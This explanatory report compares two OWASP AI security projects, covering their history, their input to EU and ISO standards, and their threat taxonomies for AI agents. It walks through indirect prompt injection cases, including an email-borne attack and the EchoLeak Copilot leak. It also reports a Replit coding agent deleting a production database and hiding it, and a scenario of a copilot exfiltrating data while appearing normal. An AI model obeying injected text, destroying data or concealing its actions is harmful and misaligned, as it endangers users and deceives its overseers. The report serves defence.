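# The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative and the OWASP AI Exchange

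## What are the two OWASP projects, and how do they divide the work?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community that produces free guidance and tools for software security. The OWASP Foundation, an American non-profit dating from 2004, backs the community (OWASP, 2025). Seven elected members set the foundation's strategy and budget, according to OWASP's *Global Board*. Two of the community's AI projects have flagship status, which OWASP gives to few projects. The AI Exchange is one long reference text on the security and privacy of every kind of AI, and its editors revise it continuously. The GenAI Security Project publishes guides and top-ten lists on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A working group within that project, the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), writes about AI agents, which the Exchange also covers.

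### Agents, threats and controls

An ordinary chatbot returns text for a person to read. An AI agent built on the same model can send an email, query a database or run code without a person approving each step. The two projects define agents differently. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* calls a system agentic if its model can specify actions "without per-action human approval". Its spectrum runs from a camera that opens a door, at the mild end, to systems that plan and run in loops with no human intervention. The ASI's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* (2025) covers only agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, so it excludes the door camera. These agents typically plan, remember and use tools.

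A threat is a way an attacker can cause harm, and a control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits it. The Exchange describes prompt injection as the key threat in most agentic systems. In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that change what a model does. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in something the model will read while working, such as a web page or an incoming email. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if the user had given them.

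If an assistant can read a company's files and send email, a stranger's message with a hidden instruction to forward last month's contracts may be enough to leak them. Drawing on the programmer Simon Willison, the AI Exchange lists three conditions for this kind of leak: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model or its agents can access sensitive data, and they can send data out. Developers can address any of these conditions by filtering what comes in, restricting which files the agent may open, or requiring a person to approve outgoing email. The Exchange advises developers to assume that some prompt injections will get past the filters, so it strongly emphasizes limiting what a deceived agent can do.

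### The AI Exchange

Rob van der Veer started the Exchange in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide, according to OWASP's history of the project. He is now Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group, an Amsterdam company that assesses software. The company donated the first framework of threats and controls, according to OWASP's *Connect with us*. The guide became the AI Exchange a year later, to stress international collaboration, in an announcement dated 24 October (Security-Insider, 2023). By then, van der Veer already sat on the European working group on security for the EU AI Act and on the group writing ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, according to Software Improvement Group's *Advancing AI Security Together*.

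OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* includes that link in the project's aim, which is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The charter also limits the subject to the security *of* AI, meaning threats to AI systems. It covers harm that an AI system does to others only when that harm results from an attack on the system. It also commits the project to a single publication with sections, to be split up only if the leaders "really need to".

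The text now begins with general controls such as governance. It then groups threats by whether they arise through use of the model, during development, or from conventional attacks on the running system. Chapters on testing and privacy follow. Anyone can propose a change through the code-sharing site GitHub, but becoming an author requires applying to join a closed group. Contributors must label significant help from AI and say what they used it for.

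### The GenAI Security Project and its work on agents

Steve Wilson, a software executive, founded the second project in May 2023. Its only product at first was a list of the ten most critical security risks in applications that use LLMs. During 2024 the group added a checklist for security chiefs, a guide to deepfakes and a survey of security products, among other documents, according to OWASP's history of the project. The group renamed itself the GenAI Security Project in March 2025, and IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond Top 10* (2025) described the former countdown of threats as a collection of strategy recommendations. The latest edition of the list came out on 3 August 2026 and draws on thousands of real incidents, according to OWASP (2026).

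The project launched the ASI in December 2024. An earlier list of LLM risks had included "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act. In the launch notice, the organisers argued that planning, long-term memory and tool use increased this risk, and that systems of many agents made human oversight hard to scale. They promised a threat model, a guide to securing agents, and a mapping of their work to other taxonomies, including the AI Exchange's.

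*Threats and Mitigations* came first, in February 2025. Over the rest of that year the group published guides to threat modelling and secure development, a report on governance and a survey of products. It also built FinBot, a simulated financial application for practising agent security. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (the Agentic Top 10), with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10, followed in December 2025, together with version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations*. The Agentic Top 10 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes version 1.1 as a minor update to bring the older guide into line with the new list. It credits the list to "hundreds of experts", while OWASP's press release (2025) puts the number at over 100.

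In 2026 the ASI published a new version of its governance report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, which VPN Central covered in *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Outside developers also donated an Agent Control Standard to the parent project. In September, OWASP (2026) described it as a step from guidance towards enforcement while an agent is running. On 10 November, OWASP released *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, the second version of its handbook for people who build and defend agents.

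### The flagship decision

Both projects became flagships in March 2025, and emails sent beforehand show that OWASP valued them for different reasons. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, sent on 16 February, van der Veer (2025) told the foundation's board that the Exchange had contributed its framework to ISO/IEC 27090 and to the security standard for the EU AI Act. He proposed a publicity campaign about how OWASP makes standards practical, and the board members who replied liked the idea.

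Nine days later Springett (2025), the board's vice chair, wrote to OWASP's project committee in *Flagship status for two AI projects*, asking it to review both projects for promotion. He listed the LLM Top 10 at OWASP's middle maturity level, "Lab", and the Exchange at the lowest, "Incubator". Starr Brown, the foundation's director of projects, replied that she would share "the standardization / legislative reasons" why the Exchange was about to attract attention. Scott Clinton, who led the GenAI project with Wilson, based his case on growth, reporting five new sponsors in a month, a community of more than 10,000 and over a thousand downloads a day across several documents. He added that the upcoming name change addressed the committee's earlier criticism.

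The committee declined to give a view on flagship status. Björn Kimminich reported on 27 February that the status did not depend on maturity levels and that only the board could decide it, because the decision involved strategic or political factors the committee could not see. Springett objected that the committee's own charter required it to evaluate such requests and make a recommendation. He said he would put a motion to the board for both projects.

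The GenAI project's newsletter reported the board's decision in March (OWASP, 2025). In the public announcement, the foundation's director, Andrew van der Stock, said that a flagship must be mature, active and strategic, and that the board votes only after a thorough evaluation. His description is hard to reconcile with the emails, at least for the committee's part. The Exchange went from the lowest maturity level to flagship, so its work on standards probably mattered a lot to the decision. Nobody in the email thread asked how two flagships on AI security would divide the subject.

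### How the two projects work

New material in the Exchange has to fit an existing text, and van der Veer, as lead editor, is responsible for the whole text. The other members of the leadership team are Aruneesh Salhotra, who handles promotion and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi, who leads on testing and training. The GenAI project has a board of directors, a core team, and, under them, working groups with their own leads. Anyone who wants to start a group submits a proposal. The core team and board vote on it by simple majority, and an approved group has some freedom to define what it produces, under the rules in OWASP's *Project Governance*. In November 2026 the project's website listed eight such initiatives.

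This arrangement lets the GenAI project move quickly into a new subject. The ASI published its first guide about two months after its launch. Each document also has a date and an edition, so two people who cite it are citing the same words. However, readers have to work out how a dozen documents fit together and which ones newer documents have superseded. Readers of the Exchange don't have to do this, but its text can change from week to week, and some pages fall out of date despite the continuous editing. In November 2026, OWASP's *AI Exchange* home page gave the length as 383 pages, while the project's sponsorship page still advertised "over 200". The Exchange also waives copyright, whereas the GenAI project asks anyone reusing its work to give credit and use a matching licence.

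Some people have worked on both projects. OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* lists Sonu Kumar and Ron F. Del Rosario as the ASI's current leads. John Sotiropoulos was still listed as a co-lead in January 2026, in his slides *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). The contributor list on the Exchange's website includes Kumar as a reviewer of the draft EU standard and Sotiropoulos as a former liaison to several institutes.

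The GenAI project has far more sponsors. It opened a sponsorship programme in November 2024 with eleven companies, most of them security vendors (OWASP, 2024). The annual price runs from $7,500 for a small start-up to $35,000 for a large company, according to OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* form. In return, companies get their logos on the project's documents and take part in joint webinars. The project's leaders state in OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* that sponsorship does not affect governance, but the project also publishes a directory of AI security products, which many of its sponsors sell. By March 2026, the sums were large enough that the foundation's board discussed separate accounts for the projects that raise and spend the most, including the GenAI project, according to the minutes in OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026).

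OWASP lists three sponsors for the AI Exchange: Straiker, Casco and AI Security Academy. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* also lists Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, as a backer of the GenAI project.

Both projects publish figures for their size, but the figures count different things. The earliest figure in the table comes from a press release about new guides (OWASP, 2024).

| Project | Date | Figure | What it counts | Given by |
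|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange | August 2026 | over 170 | members of the authors' group | OWASP |
| AI Exchange | second half of 2026 | 83 | contributors credited by name, from 25 countries | OWASP |
| GenAI Security Project | October 2024 | over 5,500 | community members | OWASP |
| GenAI Security Project | February 2025 | over 10,000 | Slack, LinkedIn and newsletter audiences together | Clinton, in the thread Springett began |
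| GenAI Security Project | March 2025 | nearly 8,000 | "active community members" | OWASP |
| GenAI Security Project | September 2026 | over 30,000 | members on LinkedIn | OWASP |

Clinton's total adds up three channels, and one person can follow all of them, so the GenAI project did not shrink between February and March 2025. The project's history dates the figure of nearly 8,000 to early 2024, which is almost certainly a mistake because the count from October of that year is lower. Most of these people follow the project but don't write or review for it. The March 2025 figure of "over 600 contributing experts" is a better measure of those who do, though OWASP did not define a contribution. The Exchange's two totals differ because one is the number of people admitted to a group and the other is the number with a credited piece of work. That work can be small or recent. Twelve of the 83 are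 credited only for reviewing the draft EU standard in summer 2026.

### Who covers what

The AI Exchange gives the fuller account of how the two projects divide the work, and it gives itself the central role. Its overview calls the Exchange the "core framework" for all AI and the GenAI project "a growing collection of documents" on generative AI. It advises readers to start with the Exchange and follow its references to other material, including the GenAI project's. It recommends the LLM Top 10 for quick awareness but warns that the list is incomplete by design. The Exchange also calls itself "the go-to single resource", in contrast to fragmented sets of separate documents. It does not name the GenAI project there, but the description fits it.

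In the GenAI project's charter, OWASP promises "comprehensive, actionable guidance and tools" for developing, deploying and governing generative AI. The charter covers safety as well as security and names agents as part of its subject. It does not mention the Exchange, and the project's leaders do not describe their work as a supplement to anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues went further and called the ASI "the foundation the AI security community stands on". The leaders of each project therefore claim to offer the comprehensive resource, and both claims include generative AI.

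The ASI's *Threats and Mitigations* leaves out threats that are not specific to agents and refers readers to the Exchange, among other sources, for those. The Exchange in turn links to *Threats and Mitigations* for more detail on threats to agents. This suggests that the Exchange provides the general account and the ASI the specialised one. But the Exchange's leaders also made agents a priority for 2026, with a workstream under Chris Cochran to expand the Exchange's coverage of systems of many autonomous agents.

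## How has the AI Exchange contributed to the EU AI Act standard and to ISO/IEC?

Van der Veer and his contributors have offered the AI Exchange's text to the group writing prEN 18282, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, and to the group that wrote the international standard ISO/IEC 27090. Van der Veer's emails and OWASP's own pages are the main evidence that the material reached both groups. Outsiders can't measure how much of it remains in the EU standard, because the committee keeps its working drafts confidential.

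### From the AI Act to a usable standard

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names five kinds of attack or weakness but leaves the technical detail to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has a cybersecurity working group, WG 5, which is drafting prEN 18282.

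After a working group finishes a draft, the national standards bodies hold a public enquiry. Adam Leon Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries have twelve weeks to vote and comment, and that outside bodies with liaison status can also comment. A second ballot, the formal vote, normally follows. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the formal vote when the enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry must then wait for the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

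A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its 2025 request, the Commission applies this presumption to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which include cybersecurity.

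One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first. The table compares its progress with that of the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. The later dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Those for prEN 18282 come from the catalogue data in iTeh's *prEN 18282* and from the German standards institute, DIN (2026).

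| Step | EN 18286 (quality management) | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 in Germany |
| Adoption or publication | 12 July 2026 | planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | October 2026 | not yet |

The result of the enquiry on prEN 18282 does not appear to be public. On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research still counted every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as under development.

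EN 18286 was cited about three months after it was published. If prEN 18282 is published on schedule and its citation takes as long, it will take legal effect around April 2027. That would leave companies some time to prepare before the duties for high-risk systems apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies those duties from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Lawmakers said they changed the timetable partly because the standards were late.

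ISO/IEC 27090 is further along but has less legal weight. An ISO/IEC working group began it in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, and the final draft followed in June 2026 (DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026)). The Serbian standards body's catalogue lists 14 October 2026 as the publication date (ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026)). The standard offers organisations guidance on detecting and mitigating attacks, but following it does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

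### How the Exchange's text reaches the committees

Van der Veer first joined WG 5 as a representative of the Netherlands. WG 5 also works with ISO on 27090, so he could contribute to both that and the EU AI Act standard. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, Van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that its part in the two standards had until then "depended completely on my personal involvement". He had been passing on text from the Exchange, where he had assembled a group of 35 experts.

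OWASP applied in January 2024 to become a liaison organisation, an outside body allowed to take part in a standards group's work. European countries approved the request after a six-week vote. OWASP pays about $700 a year for each working group it joins, and in return can read the group's documents, attend meetings and contribute text. Van der Veer also saw openings for other OWASP projects, for example in groups on security evaluation and product security.

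His role has since grown. Software Improvement Group's *Rob van der Veer* describes him as "elected co-editor" of the AI Act security standard. A 2026 OWASP conference biography describes him similarly and also names him as the official liaison between OWASP and CEN-CENELEC. An editor maintains the draft and adds agreed changes. This gives him more influence over the wording than an ordinary member, but he still needs the group's agreement and the countries' votes.

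*(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024) lists work on ISO/IEC 27090 and on ISO/IEC 27091, which deals with AI and privacy. Van der Veer was also lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090 drew on 5338, according to ISO27001security, so some of his influence on 27090 came through that earlier standard rather than the Exchange.

OWASP waives copyright in the Exchange through the CC0 1.0 licence, which does not require credit. This suits standards bodies, which sell their documents under their own copyright. For instance, CEN and CENELEC reserve all rights in prEN 18282, and downloading the draft costs €149.80 in Germany.

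The ASI's *Threats and Mitigations* has a stricter licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, which requires published adaptations to carry a matching licence. A standards body could hardly do that while reserving all rights, so it would probably need separate permission to copy passages from the guide. It could still restate the ideas in its own words, because copyright does not protect ideas. This is an inference from the licence terms, not a report of any committee turning down ASI text.

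CC0 also has a drawback for OWASP, because a committee can use the Exchange's sentences without crediting it, and readers can't tell whether uncredited text came from the Exchange.

### Doubts about OWASP and reliance on one person

Van der Veer told the board that some people involved in CEN-CENELEC had questioned OWASP's status and had not always taken the organisation seriously, because it is not an official standards body. He expected liaison status to settle the matter, since members would then see the text as input from a recognised organisation rather than something that "Rob and his team" had prepared. He also expected the work to depend less on him, because colleagues could now join meetings or stand in for him.

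His first point is convincing on formal standing, because the countries themselves voted to admit OWASP. The second has held up less well. The foundation's treasurer, Bil Corry, immediately asked how OWASP would organise its participation, and that summer the board decided that a project should coordinate OWASP's links with standards bodies. Van der Veer asked not to be part of that project, because he needed his time for the committees and the Exchange. He suggested two other people and proposed that OWASP's projects deal directly with the committees' chairs, which he said "scales better than working through me". Two years later, he was still the official liaison and had also become co-editor.

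However, OWASP credits the dozen or so reviewers mentioned earlier with work on the draft EU standard in summer 2026, around the time of the enquiry. If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, any comments these reviewers submitted to the enquiry will affect only the second version.

The same person therefore leads the project that offers the text, represents OWASP to the committee and co-edits the result. This arrangement is probably efficient, and the national votes are a real check on it, but it would be easier to judge if the committee published who contributed what.

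### What is in the draft EU standard

The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), applies to high-risk AI systems throughout their life cycle. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves the security of ordinary servers, networks and software to other standards. The version of the original proposal that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment had a broader scope that included attacks on the underlying computing infrastructure.

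The drafters set out four principles for interpreting the text:

1. The standard is for high-risk systems, but organisations can apply it to others.
2. It complements conventional security and does not replace other requirements, such as those on data governance and human oversight.
3. Security techniques for AI are still developing. If one is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.
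4. Nobody can eliminate every risk, so the aim is proportionate protection based on evidence.

Under the third principle, two providers of similar systems could take quite different measures and both follow the standard, provided each can defend its choices.

The main clauses follow the order of a security assessment. A provider first establishes how and where its system will operate, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks. It selects measures under clause 10, tests them under clause 11 and documents the work under clause 12.

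Clause 10 covers the five problems named in Article 15(5). In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the data a model learns from. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that developers use in training. Evasion means crafting an input that causes the model to make a mistake, such as an image with added noise that a recognition system misclassifies. Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions. The fifth problem is flaws in the model itself.

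For each problem, the drafters divide the measures into five kinds: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. In an example that is not from the draft, the provider of a system that ranks job applications might vet its data suppliers to prevent data poisoning and look for suspicious records to detect it. If it found any, it might withdraw the model in response and retrain it on clean data to resolve the problem. Requiring a recruiter to check rejections would be a control, since it would limit the damage from any poisoning that goes unnoticed.

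prEN 18282 uses "measure" as the general term and "control" only for measures that limit or manage an attack's consequences. In the AI Exchange, "control" also covers prevention.

### How much of the Exchange is in the standards?

The security company Akto states in a blog post that ISO/IEC 27090 and 27091 "each include 70 pages of content contributed by the Exchange". This can't be true of the 2025 draft of 27090, which had 46 pages in total according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). Seventy pages would not fit into the EU draft either, which has 57 according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If the figure has a basis, it is most likely the amount that the Exchange's contributors offered to the committees.

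Van der Veer was more specific in his February 2024 slides, where he described Exchange content as "adopted verbatim" by JTC 21. That may well have been true of the working draft at the time, but the committee then had more than two years to revise the text before the enquiry. In February 2025, he told OWASP's board that the working group had approved the draft and that the Commission and EU countries had been consulting on it since 7 February. He expected results on 7 March. iTeh's catalogue lists 27 August 2025 as the due date for the enquiry stage, but the enquiry opened in May 2026, fifteen months after the consultation began. The Exchange became a flagship in March 2025, more than a year before the draft's first public vote.

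Outsiders can't trace what changed in those fifteen months because all ongoing projects are confidential, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports in its coverage of JTC 21's work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

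The free preview of the enquiry draft, which ends partway through the definitions in clause 3, does not mention OWASP. Clause 10 follows the order of Article 15(5), whereas the Exchange groups threats by how they arise. Clause 10 therefore does not use the Exchange's overall structure, although it may include individual measures and explanations from the Exchange.

The text may also show the Exchange's influence in two places. The drafters took their definition of a data poisoning attack, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, to which the Exchange also contributed. An annex of recommended organisational controls includes applying good software engineering practice to AI development, and Van der Veer argued in his 2024 slides that AI teams often lack such practice. Neither is strong evidence, since many specialists define poisoning in similar terms and give the same advice about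 engineering.

The overlap in subject matter is easier to see for ISO/IEC 27090. ISO27001security reports that the published standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page of advice on each. The Exchange covers these threats too, but so does most writing on AI security. OWASP now says that the Exchange "shaped" 27090 and the draft EU standard. That claim is easier to defend than a page count, and van der Veer's roles make it plausible. Comparing the Exchange's submissions with the final texts would show how far it is true.

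### Does the draft EU standard cover AI agents?

prEN 18282 applies to all high-risk AI systems, so it would cover a high-risk AI agent, but its contents list shows no clause specifically on agents. The nearest is clause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, including LLMs. That clause is roughly a page long and follows about eleven pages on the five problems from Article 15(5). The contents list does not divide it into prevention, detection and the other kinds of measure.

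The draft defines indirect prompt injection only by how the attack gets in. Limiting what an agent is allowed to do after an attack succeeds is a separate problem, which the draft may address under a heading that does not mention agents.

EU lawmakers have meanwhile begun to treat agents as a separate category. The European Union's 2026 amendments list the types of AI that an assessment body can apply to evaluate. They place "agentic AI" under emerging technologies and give it a different code from generative AI. A body designated for agentic systems could therefore assess a company's agent under a cybersecurity standard that has no clause named for such systems.

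## Where do their accounts of threats to AI agents overlap, and where do they disagree?

The two projects agree on most of what can go wrong with an AI agent and on most of the defences. They disagree about how to classify the threats. The ASI gives agents their own list, while the AI Exchange covers agents under the threats it already lists for all AI.

### Which systems count as agents

The ASI writes only about agents built on LLMs, while the Exchange treats agency as a matter of degree. It calls a system "mildly" agentic if it performs actions, "fairly" agentic if it also plans, and "quite" agentic if it also runs in loops. A "very" agentic system does all of this without human intervention.

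The Exchange's example at the mild end, the door-opening camera, closely resembles a worked example in the ASI's *Threats and Mitigations*, a smart-home security system with cameras. The ASI had to assume that LLM agents manage this system. One risk is that an attacker convinces it that unlocking doors at night is normal. A camera that runs on ordinary image recognition has no instructions to override, but someone could still fool it with a manipulated image. The Exchange classes that attack as evasion, and it is outside the ASI's scope.

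### The ASI's route from an architecture to ten risks

The ASI starts from a reference architecture, a diagram of the parts that most agents have. These include an application, one or more language models, tools, long-term memory and other data sources. A multi-agent system also has messages between the agents and often a coordinating agent.

Version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* derives 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, from this architecture. Developers find the relevant ones by answering six questions: whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, or needs people in order to work, and whether the system contains several agents. Each "yes" adds threats. Stored memory, for instance, adds memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent later trusts, and cascading hallucinations, in which something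 the model made up is stored or passed on and leads to further errors.

The Agentic Top 10 condenses this material into the ten most critical risks, which OWASP (2025) presents as a "clear starting point" for builders and defenders. It drops the separate headings for some threats, including resource overload and untraceable actions, and adds one for supply-chain attacks. The text of version 1.1 still says that supply-chain attacks need not be listed as a separate threat because the LLM Top 10 covers them, but the table a few pages later lists Supply Chain Compromise as T17. The explanation is probably left over from the first edition.

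### The Exchange's threat matrix

The AI Exchange sorts threats into a matrix of 18 categories, based on what the attacker harms, how, and where the attacker gets in. Seven categories concern changes to a model's behaviour, which an attacker can cause by giving a running model deceptive input, breaking into the system it runs on, or corrupting the model or its data during development. No category is reserved for agents. The Exchange's overview of agentic AI offers "attention points" and is explicitly "not a separate threat landscape".

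This approach also shapes the Exchange's questions for developers. One is whether the model can trigger actions, such as closing a watertight door on a ship. If it can, this adds no new threats, but it usually raises the impact of those the developer has already found. In the ASI's version, the question about tools adds six threats.

The Exchange makes one exception in OWASP's *Input threats*, which lists "agent message structure manipulation", in which an attacker forges or alters the structured messages that agents exchange. The matrix has no row for this threat, so the editors may have added it without updating the matrix.

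### How the ten entries match the Exchange

Among the Exchange's controls, *least model privilege* means giving a model only the permissions its task requires. *Oversight* means that people or fixed rules check the model's behaviour. *Input segregation* keeps untrusted text apart from instructions. *Augmentation data* is whatever a system adds to the model's input, such as memories, retrieved documents and standing instructions.

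The table compares the Agentic Top 10, as Sotiropoulos describes it both alone and with colleagues, with the nearest material in the Exchange. "Stated" means the Exchange's editors themselves place the problem in that part of the Exchange, though without using the ASI's numbers. "Inferred" means the match is based only on comparing the two descriptions.

| Agentic Top 10 entry | What goes wrong | Nearest threat in the Exchange | Main controls in the Exchange | Match |
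|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's goal | Prompt injection; the hijacked goal is its impact | Input segregation, least model privilege, oversight | Stated |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses permitted tools harmfully | Prompt injection that triggers unwanted actions | Least model privilege, oversight | Inferred |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | Agent message structure manipulation, for forged identities only | Least model privilege, model access control | Stated |
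| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a malicious outside component | Supply-chain model poisoning and generic supply-chain threats | Supply chain management | Inferred |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Output that contains conventional injection | Agent sandboxing, encoding of model output | Inferred |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information steers later behaviour | Prompt injection or data poisoning | Augmentation data integrity | Stated |
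| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages | Agent message structure manipulation | Model access control, checks outside the agents' prompts | Stated |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None; a design principle warns of cascades | Limited trust between agents, monitoring of the whole group | Inferred |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None; deceived users are a consequence of manipulated behaviour | Oversight, AI transparency | Inferred |
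| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent pursues its own course | None for misalignment; prompt injection or memory manipulation for much deceptive reasoning | Oversight, monitoring of use | Partly stated |

The first seven entries in the Initiative's Top 10 (ASI01 to ASI07) have at least a partial counterpart among the Exchange's threats. Rogue Agents (ASI10) has a counterpart only where an attack causes the agent's deceptive reasoning. Cascading Failures (ASI08) and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) have no counterpart because they describe consequences, which can follow from an attack or an ordinary error.

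### One email in both schemes

Suppose a company's email assistant can read an employee's messages and files and can send email. A stranger sends the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant follows those instructions and sends the stranger a confidential file.

Sotiropoulos illustrates Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) with a similar case, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions, without the victim clicking on anything. OWASP's definition of ASI01, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes, covers manipulation of "an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways" by techniques that include prompts, deceptive tool outputs and malicious files. The email case clearly fits that definition. It also fits Tool Misuse (ASI02), since the assistant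 put a legitimate email tool to harmful use, and Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) if the assistant had more access than it needed.

The threats in *Threats and Mitigations* overlap in the same way. OWASP lists eleven threats to an office copilot and illustrates eight of them with indirect prompt injection. Under Tool Misuse, the stolen data is sent out in a calendar invitation. Under Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, the copilot sends data out instead of summarising the user's email. Under Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours, it sends data out and also summarises the email correctly, so the user notices nothing.

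The Exchange classifies the threat as indirect prompt injection and advises treating goal hijacking as an impact. It then checks for Willison's three conditions for a data leak, known as the "lethal trifecta", and the email assistant meets all three. If leaked data were the company's only concern and the assistant had no way to send any, the Exchange would call the threat theoretical and leave it untreated. Removing the email tool may not be enough to stop the assistant from sending data, because a link or an image in its answer can also carry data to an outside server.

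The Exchange's defences then focus on limiting the damage. Writing a summary only requires reading some messages, so least model privilege would prevent the assistant from opening unrelated files or sending anything. If it needs to send email for other tasks, oversight could mean a rule that blocks unknown addresses or a person who approves each message. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, since an attacker who can override the model's instructions can also override a limit written into them. The Exchange adds that an agent with many tools can combine them in more ways than its designers can list in advance, so the limits and monitoring have to work while the agent is running.

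Sotiropoulos recommends much the same for the Copilot case, including least privilege, content checks, monitoring and separation of duties. The projects differ more on how far to trust AI as a defence. The ASI recommends having a second model audit an agent for changes in its goals, and requiring several agents to agree before a high-risk action. The Exchange warns developers against using agents for security features such as access control, because attackers can manipulate those agents too. A second model can help detect attacks, but a message that deceives the assistant may also deceive its auditor, so fixed limits on permissions should come first. The ASI also recommends such limits, so this is more a difference of emphasis than a contradiction.

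### Sorting by failure or by cause

The ASI's scheme is quick to use. A manager can understand "the agent misused its email tool" without knowing how a language model handles its input. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also give a real incident for most of the ten entries. After an incident, people usually see the failure first and may need days to establish the cause. The Exchange's editors also accept that top-ten lists have a use, describing them as "more for awareness".

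A drawback of the Agentic Security Initiative's list is that one attack can fall under several entries. If a company logs the email incident under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03, its annual figures will show three problems, even though one fix, removing the agent's permission to send email, would have prevented the leak.

Even the ASI's own documents classify the same incidents differently. In one, an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into the code of Amazon Q, a programming assistant. In another, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and then hid what it had done. At the launch of the Agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues listed Amazon Q under Tool Misuse and Replit under Rogue Agents. Version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations* was meant to match the new list, but it puts both under supply-chain attacks. Amazon Q fits either label, but Replit fits the supply-chain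 label poorly, because the ASI attributes that incident to weak separation between testing and production, tools without a sandbox, and unchecked prompts.

Sorting by cause reduces this problem by directing attention to where the attacker got in, but it doesn't eliminate it. A document planted in a company's knowledge base may count as indirect prompt injection if it contains instructions, as data poisoning if it contains false facts, or as both. OWASP acknowledges that some attacks have several steps and so combine several threats. A cause can also be too broad to be informative. For example, prompt injection may produce an offensive reply or leak a contract, which a company would handle very differently.

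The Exchange's scheme is better for counting incidents and choosing controls. The Agentic Top 10 is better for a first briefing or for checking that a design review has not missed an obvious failure. A company can combine them by recording each incident's cause and failure separately. The email incident would then appear once, with indirect prompt injection as the cause and Agent Goal Hijack as the failure.

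### What the ASI covers more fully

The ASI covers cascading failures in much more detail than the Exchange. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting down systems, causing an outage. The false alert might come from an attacker or from a hallucination. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and dividing agents into segments so that one error cannot spread everywhere. The Exchange's overview warns that a weakness in one layer can spread to others, but it doesn't explain how a cascade develops. It also rules out transitive trust, meaning that an agent should not trust an unfamiliar agent merely because another agent does.

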